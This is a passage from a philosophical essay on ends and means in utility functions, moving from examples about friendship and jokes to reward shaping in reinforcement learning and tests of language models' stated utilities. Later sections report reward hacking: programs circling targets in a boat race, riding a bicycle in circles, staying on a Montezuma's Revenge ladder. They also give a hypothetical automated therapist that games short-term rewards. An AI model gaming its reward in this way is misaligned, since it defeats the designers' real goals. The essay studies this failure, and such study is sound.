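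A utility function that is a sum in one vocabulary may not be a sum in another. Suppose his is ln h + ln a, so that each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. Substituting T − h for a gives ln h + ln(T − h), whose second term contains both variables. Since ln h + ln a = ln(h · a), he prefers whichever week has the larger product. If he has two and a half free hours, he would rather spend one of them with friends (1 · 1.5 = 1.5) than two (2 · 0.5 = 1). If he has six, he would rather spend two (2 · 4 = 8) than one (1 · 5 = 5). His ranking of hours with friends depends on T, so preferential independence fails and no change of scale will turn the function into a sum of a T term and an h term.

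It is tempting to conclude that h and a must be the right variables for this man, because they give a sum. But define x as h² · a. Then

ln h + ln a = ln x − ln h

which is also a sum, and friendship now appears with a minus sign. Requiring a sum rules out some vocabularies without leaving only one.

### Jokes that always get a laugh

Suppose the woman gets one laugh for every two jokes she tells. We could say she gets 1 point per joke, or 2 points per laugh. An evening with six jokes has three laughs, so it scores 6 either way. Half a point per joke plus 1 point per laugh also gives 6. We couldn't tell from any evening she has had which description is correct.

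This looks like the man's free time again, but T = h + a is true by arithmetic, while "two jokes, one laugh" is true only because of how her friends behave. Once the language can express a joke that falls flat, the descriptions disagree:

| Evening | 1 point per joke | 2 points per laugh |
|---|---|---|
| Six jokes, three laughs | 6 | 6 |
| Four jokes, no laughs | 4 | 0 |
| Two jokes, two laughs | 2 | 4 |

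She prefers the second evening to the third if she values jokes, and the third to the second if she values laughs. So we can tell a difference in what someone wants from a difference in notation by asking whether any possible choice would reveal it, even a choice they will never face.

But the answer depends on which outcomes we count as possible, even for the man. Suppose he starts reading in a crowded café, where he is neither with friends nor alone. If his ends are friendship and solitude, the obvious extension of his utility function is still 2h + a, and an hour in the café is worth 0. If his ends are free time and friendship, the obvious extension is T + h, with café time included in T, and the hour is worth 1. Both functions fit all his earlier preferences. Another hour of work is worth 0 under both, so he can find out which is right by asking himself whether he would rather spend the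 hour reading in the café than working.

Neither vocabulary commits him to an answer, because he could subtract the café hours from T + h if he doesn't care about them. But the two formulas lead us to expect different things in a case that neither was written for, so choosing between them also means guessing what else he would like.

### Whether the list is only a convention

The division into ends and means may be a convention, like the choice between giving a ship's position as distances north and east or as a bearing and a range. On this view, a person's preferences among whole outcomes are facts about him, and the list of ends is just a way of describing them. *Dumb Dichotomies in Ethics, Part 2* partly supports this view, since it tries to dissolve the dichotomy "partially" while granting that it is often useful.

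This is correct about the man's solitude as long as his week contains only friends, solitude and work. It is wrong about the jokes, because the woman's choice of notation doesn't determine whether she would enjoy telling a joke to a silent room.

A conventionalist can more carefully claim that once we have described every possible outcome, including details like flat jokes and cafés, and given each a utility, which terms we write in the formula is a matter of convention. This is much more plausible, but we still need to say what "terminal" means, because the terms of the formula clearly aren't a reliable guide.

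The causal definition does better here. *Terminal vs. Instrumental* models reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect, and defines a terminal preference as one that a person derives locally, from the event itself and not from its further consequences. A laugh is an effect of a joke, so we can ask whether the woman would want the joke without it. But an hour alone is itself an hour of free time, not a cause of one, and it adds 1 to the man's total in T + h just as directly as it does in 2h + a. So solitude dropped out of the formula without becoming a means to anything.

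That is enough to reject the definition by terms. If a utility function has no term for something, that shows only that its other variables already account for it. However, we can't use the causal definition to determine whether the man values his quiet Tuesday because he is alone or because he is free, because "an hour alone" and "a free hour" describe the same event, and an event can't cause itself.

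### Variables that anyone would notice

Some variables may be better than others, regardless of who uses them. In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a small number of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one really are alike, as two electrons are alike in charge, whereas two grue things may have little in common except that they fit the definition. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how directly we can define them from the perfectly natural ones. If Lewis was right, we could require utility functions to use natural variables, rather than whatever terms we choose.

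Lewis's standard is hard to apply to friendship, which is far removed from properties like electric charge. The AI researcher John Wentworth offers a more practical standard in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), using the concept of a tree. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so you can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a completely different picture of the world could pick out this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

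This standard rules out h² · a, because h and a are better predictors of anything that number could help predict. But solitude (a) and free time (T) both pass. An alien observer might use the man's free time to predict how rested he is, and his hours alone to predict how much he reads. The standard therefore doesn't favour 2h + a over T + h.

People also care about differences that are of little use to anyone else. Someone may want Lincoln's pen and not a perfect copy, even though an observer interested in prediction has every reason to put the two pens in one category. We could describe this preference in natural terms by tracing each pen's history, but that history is worth describing because the person cares about it. Natural variables help other people understand what someone values, but they don't determine it.

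### The variables a person thinks with

Wentworth thinks a person's values are a function of the variables in her own model of the world, because he rules out two alternatives. The inputs can't be complete physical descriptions, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They can't be her experiences either, because she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, though she will never find out. She might also pay to have her name engraved on a plaque that leaves the solar system on a spacecraft. If the engraver left it off, she wouldn't have got what she paid for, even though she would never know.

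On this view, the man's list of ends is a fact about his mind. If he decides each week how much to work, and then whether to see anyone, his variables are free time and friendship. If he instead has separate wishes for company and for quiet, solitude is on his list. Two men could therefore rank every possible week the same way and still have different ends.

One set of variables can also be more practical to think in than another. Wentworth points out that nobody needs to work out how good the whole world is to make a choice. If a utility function is a sum of terms and a choice affects only one of them, the person choosing can compare the options on that term and ignore the rest. When the man wonders whether to leave work early to meet friends, 2h + a is easier to use because only h changes, while both terms change in T + h. When he wonders whether to invite someone over on a quiet evening,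 T + h is easier, since only h changes there and both terms of 2h + a do. So the more convenient vocabulary depends on which decision he faces most often.

That suggests a difficulty, because he faces both. He surely has the concepts of solitude, company and free time, and moves between them without noticing. If his concepts fix the variables, and these three overlap, there may be no fact about which two his values are written in. I expect most people are like this about most things, although the café example shows that an unusual case can sometimes force a decision.

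We also can't always discover his variables by watching him. Wentworth notes that someone's choices can't reveal how much he values the happiness of people those choices never affect. The man may still care about them, and a hypothetical choice might reveal that he does.

Wentworth is interested in this because he wants to know what an AI system would have to learn to help someone. In his example, a system asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low rankings to the worlds where they notice mass graves, and the system concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Killings and visible killings always occur together in the pictures, as the jokes and the laughs did, so the rankings fit both a desire to prevent killings and a desire to keep them hidden, and the system wrongly infers the second.

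One of her variables may correspond to nothing in the world. She might want ghosts to be happy, for example, and not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate that value. Wentworth calls the general problem of matching the variables in someone's head to things outside it the "pointers problem", and he doubts that the concept of a ghost has any match. Yet the wish is as much a part of her as her wish for laughter. A utility function can include it only if the function is defined over her concepts rather than over the actual contents of the universe.

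### Values without a bottom level

The theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from outcomes, give each a utility, and calculate the expected utility of an option from them. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without this division. In Jeffrey's theory a person both believes and desires propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will see my friends tonight". If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

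Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ given p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ given p) + …

So a proposition is as desirable as the average of the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each is. Let p be "the woman sees her friends tonight". There is an 80% chance that they laugh at her jokes, which has a desirability of 10, and a 20% chance that the jokes fall flat, which has a desirability of 5. Then

Des(p) = 10 · 0.8 + 5 · 0.2 = 9

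The 10 can also be an average. Perhaps their laughter has a desirability of 8 if Tom is there and 12 if he isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. We could divide those cases again, and their parts would still have to average to 8 and 12. Jeffrey's main condition on preferences, Averaging, is the weaker requirement that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both.

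As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey's theory removes the distinction between desirability and expected desirability, since nothing in its formula has to be an ultimate outcome. Yudkowsky treated confusing a utility with an expected utility as a type error, but in Jeffrey's theory they are the same type. The theorem that supports the theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, even assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, for example by adding how some coin would land.

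Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is one complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate from a description of it. If the universe consists of quarks and the woman cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski would start with whatever she can think about, and treat chairs as no less basic than quarks. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

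His main example is a button. You get a utility of 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do, and you may wait as long as you like. No program could calculate the utility of every complete history, because however many days you have waited, you might still press it tomorrow. But you can evaluate your prospects as you go. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 chance that you will never press it, a 1/4 chance that you will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Your prospects are worth 0 at the start. After one day without a press, the chance that you ever will is 1/3, and your prospects are worth about −3.3. After two days, the chance is 1/5 and they are worth −6.

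A critical reviewer of the post replied that this works only because the probabilities are so well behaved. If a randomly chosen computer program presses the button only when it halts, no method can calculate the chance of a press. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate. Demski later conceded that he had combined three separate points to make a sharper contrast, and said that most of the insights were Jeffrey's. The point about what computers can calculate is the weakest of the three, and the claim that we can evaluate propositions without first evaluating worlds doesn't depend on it.

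I think this helps with the man's solitude. If he can think about hours with friends and hours alone, he can think about every combination of the two. "Seven free hours" means "seven with friends and none alone, or six and one, or five and two", and so on. Each of these propositions has a desirability, and so do "three hours alone" and "some time with friends". Jeffrey's theory needs no list of terms, so nothing can disappear from it when we change variables.

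The drawback of Jeffrey's notion of desirability is that it doesn't distinguish ends from means. The brother finds a clear blood test highly desirable in this sense because it indicates that his sister is probably well, even though he wants the result neither as an end nor as a means. Similarly, a woman who values jokes and a woman who values laughs will find "I tell six jokes tonight" equally desirable if both expect three laughs.

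The two women should disagree about "I tell six jokes and nobody laughs". But Jeffrey leaves out of a person's preferences any proposition she gives zero probability. If both women are certain that every second joke gets a laugh, his theory leaves this proposition out for both of them and can't tell them apart.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this feature of the theory "austerity" and defends it. Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including "if it rains, a nuclear war occurs, and if it doesn't, aliens attack". It does seem unreasonable to ask anyone to rank that. But austerity also excludes preferences about the experience machine for anyone who is sure that nobody will ever build one, even though her answer to Nozick's question could tell us something about what she wants. The loss may be small in practice,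 because few people are certain that their jokes will work, and the theory covers preferences about a joke falling flat if that has even a tiny probability.

Bolker's theorem has a stranger consequence. Suppose the woman's evening will be either good or bad, and consider two descriptions of her:

| | Chance of a good evening | Desirability if good | Desirability if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 40% | 3 | −2 |
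| Second description | 70% | 3 | −7 |

The average is 0 in both descriptions, and both give the same ranking to every proposition that combines part of the good case with part of the bad, such as "the evening is good, or it is bad and a coin lands heads". That proposition is worth (0.4 · 3 − 0.3 · 2) / 0.7, or about 0.86, in the first description and (0.7 · 3 − 0.15 · 7) / 0.85, or about 1.24, in the second. Both numbers lie between 0 and 3, so the proposition ranks above the average and below the good case either way. Her preferences therefore fit both the first description, in which she expects a bad evening and mildly dislikes the prospect, and the second, in which she expects a good evening and dreads the alternative. The ambiguity goes away only if her preferences are unbounded or if we add further conditions.

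We could just ask her whether she expects a good evening. The philosopher James Joyce thinks reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what a person believes. If he is right, her preferences don't settle every fact about her mind, so there may still be a truth about which list of ends is hers, even though two lists fit the same preferences.

### How finely to divide outcomes

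Savage and Jeffrey both leave open which differences between outcomes should count. Savage requires an outcome to specify everything that matters to the person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough, because lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and if she might share it with a friend who loves lemonade, it also has to include whether she does.

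Savage's theory then requires impossible options, because it needs an option for every assignment of outcomes to states. One of these gives her lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. The more carefully we describe the outcomes, the more of the options become impossible. Jeffrey's theory avoids this particular problem, since she never has to consider a contradiction.

But finer descriptions create a difficulty for any theory that tests preferences against axioms. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents made Allais's pair of choices, which no utility function over the prizes could fit. John Broome suggested that the prizes may have been badly described. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 may be worse than winning nothing when you would probably have won nothing anyway. If we count these as two outcomes, the regretful "nothing" appears only in the first choice, and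 Independence no longer connects the two choices. The respondents' choices are then consistent with expected utility.

The regret is real enough, so this seems fair. But the same method removed the cycle from the buyer's preferences among cars, and it could make any choices consistent with the axioms. How far can we take it before the axioms no longer rule anything out?

The encyclopedia describes several replies. One is to consider all of a person's preferences together and accept a finer description only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This would allow regret, which explains much of what people do, but would probably rule out an outcome invented to excuse a single odd choice. Another reply, which Broome has discussed, is that a person can reasonably care about only some differences. Some philosophers accept that the axioms rule nothing out, and treat expected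 utility as a way to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires rather than as a standard she might fail to meet.

I find the limit on reasonable differences the most natural of these, but it requires us to decide which differences are worth caring about before the axioms can rule out any preference. If we decide that regret counts and the weekday doesn't, we have already made a judgment about values in choosing the vocabulary, before assigning any numbers.

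Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework that at least makes these decisions explicit. A person sees each option as a bundle of properties. Some belong to the option itself, such as the size of a prize. Some relate it to the alternatives, such as being less than she could have had for certain. Others belong to the situation in which she is choosing. We can then state which properties may count as reasons and see which preferences follow. This comes close to writing down the variables a person thinks with, but it doesn't tell us which properties should count as reasons.

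### When someone gives up the vocabulary

So far the person has only added concepts to their vocabulary, such as flat jokes or cafés, but people also discard old ones. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what should happen to a utility function when the concepts in it turn out to be wrong. An artificial agent might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it can't work out how well it is meeting its goal.

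De Blanc proposes translating between the models with a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. Each new state gets the utility of the old state it matches. If it matches several old states with different probabilities, it gets the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

He chooses the map by comparing the two models' predictions. He translates a state in the new model into the old one and uses the old model to predict the result of an action. He then translates that result back with a second map and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. He does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations each model predicts for the agent. The best pair of maps makes all these differences as small as possible. If the two models have exactly the same structure, the map should match them up perfectly, whatever names they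 use.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five places. The second column below shows the matches from the best map found in ten searches from random starting points. The last column applies the same map to an invented agent that values the four old places at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

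| New place | Matching old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if old places count 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most people would expect that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc mentions that one could, at a stretch, tell it to stop one place short because the corridor is longer than it thought. That reading has some basis, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old model. In the new model, three steps from the left end is place 4, one short of the right end. The agent's old utility function gave no way to tell the two goals apart, just as the woman's evenings gave no way to tell jokes from laughs. Under the map, the goal becomes the right end because the agent can see the ends, which makes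 them important for prediction.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem*, who compares that problem with de Blanc's, suggests that the agent instead keep one loose original model forever, with its utilities attached, and consider a new theory only if it comes with an interpretation in terms of the original. The agent's values would then always have a meaning. But someone whose original model included ghosts could never quite accept that there aren't any, because she would have to interpret something in every new theory as a ghost.

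De Blanc ends by pointing out that people go through such crises too, and that we should find out how they deal with them. A woman who stops believing in ghosts might, without being mistaken about ghosts, either drop her wish for their happiness or decide that she had really wanted to respect the dead, and start keeping promises she made to her grandmother.

Or suppose the woman who gives 2 points to each laugh learns that half of her friends' laughter is polite. Her old word "laugh" now covers both laughs of amusement and laughs of kindness. If the two sound the same and lead to the same sort of evening, a map based on prediction will match both to the old "laugh" and give each 2 points. She might agree with that, or she might say that she had only ever wanted to amuse people but had no way of saying so until now.

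## A reward function that pays for means

When the woman learns that some of the laughter was polite, she can reconsider what she meant by a laugh, but a computer program that learns by trial and error has only the numbers its designers gave it. In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward function gives the program a number, its reward, after each step. The program gradually learns to act in whatever way collects the most reward. If we treat a whole run as an outcome, its utility is the total reward the program collected.

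Designers often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because a program rewarded only for reaching the goal may never reach it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two cases where this went wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, and the program learned to ride in circles. In a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, a program rewarded for hitting targets along the course circled through the same targets and never completed a lap.

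### An advance that has to be repaid

A small example shows when such rewards change what a program pursues. Suppose the program starts one step away from a halfway point. From there, it can take one more step to the goal or go back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9, so going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 · 1 = 0.9.

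Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.45 each time the program reaches the halfway point. Finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.35. Going back and forth forever is worth

0.45 + 0.9² · 0.45 + 0.9⁴ · 0.45 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37

so the best plan is never to finish. A bonus below about 0.21 would have been harmless. But that limit depends on γ, and if γ were 0.99, it would be only about 0.02.

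In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one way of adding rewards is always safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every move. The best behaviour then stays the same, whatever the environment is like. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition that Φ must be zero wherever a run ends.

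If Φ is 0.5 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere, reaching the halfway point still earns 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. But going back to the start now earns −0.5, or −0.45 after one step of discounting, so each round trip earns nothing. Going on to the goal earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the whole trip from start to goal is worth 0.45 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.9, the same as with no bonus.

| | Goal only | Bare bonus | Φ = 0.5 at halfway | Φ = 0.9 at start, 1 at halfway |
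|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Halfway to start | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| Halfway to goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Endless trips* | 0 | 2.37 | 0 | −0.9 |
| *Finishing* | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0 |

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Each Φ between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it can't affect the ranking because it is the same for every run from the same start. This depends on the condition about endings, because nothing else removes the last Φ. If Φ were −2 at the goal, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 · 2 = −0.72, and the endless trips would rank higher.

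The safe version gives the program a bonus for reaching the halfway point and subtracts it when the program leaves. With the bare bonus, the program keeps that reward and also gets the full reward for the goal, so the reward function counts the same value twice, as the woman's list could do with micromorts and jokes.

In the last column, Φ is what the program can expect to earn from each place if it acts well. Reaching the goal now earns nothing, and the only nonzero reward is a penalty for turning back. Anyone who inferred the program's ends from this reward function would conclude that it has no goal and only dislikes retracing its steps. Yet finishing still beats the endless trips by 0.9, as in the first column. Like rewriting a utility function in other variables, this changes the apparent ends but not the preferences.

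A reward function of this kind can speed up learning, since each bad move lowers the reward immediately. But the numbers have to be accurate. According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and others found in 2024 that programs did poorly when the learned rewards were only approximately right.

### How small a mistake can be harmful

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a reward function mixes ends and means without asking for anything back. They distinguish the reward of a state, which the program earns there, from its value, which also includes what it can expect to earn later. (This is the distinction between utility and expected utility in the example of the penicillin.) Their "degree of conflation" is the share β in

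(1 − β) · reward + β · value

where β = 0 gives the correct reward function, and β = 1 treats every means as if it were an end.

The example has three states. The program earns 0 in a common state, −1 at an instrumental goal and a large reward M at a terminal goal. When it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise stays there. It can go directly from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, or stay at the instrumental goal for any number of steps. It always returns from the terminal goal to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

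Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best plan is to keep moving. In the 2025 version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues give its average reward as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 here. The program spends most of its time waiting in the common state, so a reward of 100 adds little to the average.

| State | Reward | Value, compared with the common state | Mixture with β = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
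| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The instrumental goal has nearly as high a value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Under the mixture, a program that keeps moving averages about 1.0 per step, while one that stops at the instrumental goal gets 1.9. A program that maximizes the mixture therefore stops there, and by the designer's standard it gets −1 per step forever, the lowest possible average. With these numbers, the switch from moving to stopping happens when β is just over 2%.

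The theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, maximising the mixture produces this worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For example, the proof shows that 10% conflation is enough when M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions behind the harm. The program can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some state that has a high value but earns well below the average. A slight mistake is less dangerous where the first condition doesn't hold. If the program left the common state in half its attempts instead of one in a hundred, β would have to exceed about 58% before the program stopped at the instrumental goal.

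They prove the theorem only for this example, and expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases. Their best real case is from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained programs on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder to finish the level, and finishing it ends the game. The learned reward function gave high rewards for climbing the ladder, and the program stayed at the top indefinitely. Both conditions hold here, because the program could finish the level only once but could stand on the ladder for any length of time.

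Therapists treat people who wash their hands compulsively by asking them to hold off for a minute, then for longer. In a hypothetical case from the paper, an automated therapist earns a reward for each short abstention. It might keep arranging short abstentions and never cure anyone, because a cured patient stops coming. The designer could correct this fault once it was noticeable, but the program might then pursue some other intermediate step.

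### What choices leave open

Designers increasingly infer reward functions from people's choices, and they can easily mistake means for ends when they do. The paper by Marklund and colleagues opens with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

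A common method of learning a reward function shows people two short clips of a program's behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards in it, and choose the better one more reliably when the difference is large. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if this assumption is correct, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every possible move. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their answers would only rank the clips, whereas the frequency of mistakes shows how close two clips are.

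But people who see a clip that ends next to the goal will probably give it credit for what comes next. Suppose they add the value of the last state to the rewards they saw, and each question compares two single steps from the same place. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited answers, the method learns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, a program that maximises this learned function behaves as badly as possible if M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

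Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour can't distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions, assuming she is more likely to take an action the better it is and her mistakes follow a known pattern. If she is walking from start to goal, her behaviour fits "goal only" in the table above and both columns with a Φ equally well. Observation can rule out the bare bonus, because she would turn back more often under it.

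Asking her about gambles doesn't help either. If she has von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences over gambles on whole histories, they determine the total reward of each history, up to the choice of zero and unit, but not how much of that total comes from each step. Two people could therefore have the same utility function over complete lives even if one enjoys the journey and the other only the arrival.

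Restricting the vocabulary can remove this ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers reward functions that attach rewards only to states and not to moves between them. If we could see a person's best behaviour in every possible task, two such functions would fit it equally well only if they differed by a constant. This vocabulary can't express a reward for reaching the halfway point and a penalty for leaving it, because both attach to moves. But people may care about moves, as when someone is glad to leave the dentist but doesn't enjoy being on the pavement outside.

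Chance creates another ambiguity. If half of the woman's jokes get a laugh and she can't predict which, we can't tell from when she tells jokes whether she values the jokes or the laughs, though the difference would matter with a livelier audience. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, we may learn almost nothing from behaviour in one environment about the rewards in another wherever the odds differ.

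All these results assume that we know how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. For the woman, the possibilities include these:

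- She wants nothing, and tells jokes because that is simply what she does.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she does it.
- At each moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always makes the worst choice.

The second is the old function that assigns 1 to whatever someone does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any explanation that produces her behaviour must contain at least about as much information as the behaviour, and these three add almost nothing to it. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were, so it is probably longer. Reversing the sensible explanation, so that she hates laughter and plans against her own wishes, makes it hardly any longer.

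The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that human biases are complicated. They acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language, and assume one in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. Those assumptions seem reasonable.

In practice, nobody thinks the woman hates laughter. We assume that people usually choose things they want, which rules out most of the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and think people must share some, since we often agree about what others want. But this rough assumption doesn't settle the difficult cases. If the woman imitates Tom's stammer and regrets it the next morning, she may have wanted the laugh more than she wanted to spare him, or she may have made a mistake. We can ask her, but then we need another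 assumption about whether she was right in the evening or in the morning.

### Testing language models for means and ends

Researchers have tried to find means and ends in the stated preferences of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and used many such answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

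To test for instrumental values, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. They then asked whether a reward for each ending could account for the utilities of both starting situations and both endings.

Suppose a promotion has a utility of 10 and no promotion has a utility of 0. If working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and coasting gives 20%, then someone who cares only about the promotion should assign working hard a utility of 0.7 · 10 = 7 and coasting a utility of 2. A model that assigns 5 to both doesn't match these values, and Mazeika and colleagues call the size of the mismatch the instrumentality loss.

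The loss fell substantially as the models got larger. The loss stayed high when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion after hard work. They conclude that larger models value some outcomes as means to an end.

The unrealistic probabilities are a useful control because they show that rewards for the endings don't fit just any set of utilities. But people write approvingly of both hard work and promotions, so a model could learn to rate each highly without connecting them, and its utilities might still come close to 7 and 2. A better test would be to tell the model that this employer promotes people who coast. If it values hard work only as a means, the two utilities should swap.

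Forcing a model to choose between two answers also makes indifference harder to detect. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and treated this pattern as indifference. They give evidence for that reading, and it makes sense when a model has no other way to call two outcomes equal. Rowland's question about the experience machine had the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed similar across seven languages and several ways of wording and labelling the options.

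It is less clear how much these utilities affect what a model does. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

The study is at best indirect evidence about human values. Language models learn from human writing, so their answers may reflect how people usually describe hard work and promotion rather than how any one person values them. A model might produce consistent utilities by averaging the views of millions of inconsistent writers.

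The same test would work on a person if we used her own probabilities. Suppose the woman gives an evening full of laughter 10 and a quiet evening 0, and we think that inviting her friends gives a 70% chance of laughter. If she gives "I invite my friends" 8 instead of 7, the extra point might come from enjoying the invitation for its own sake or, as with the antibiotic, from an effect that the scenario leaves out. Or she may think the chance of laughter is 80%, in which case she values the invitation only as a means.
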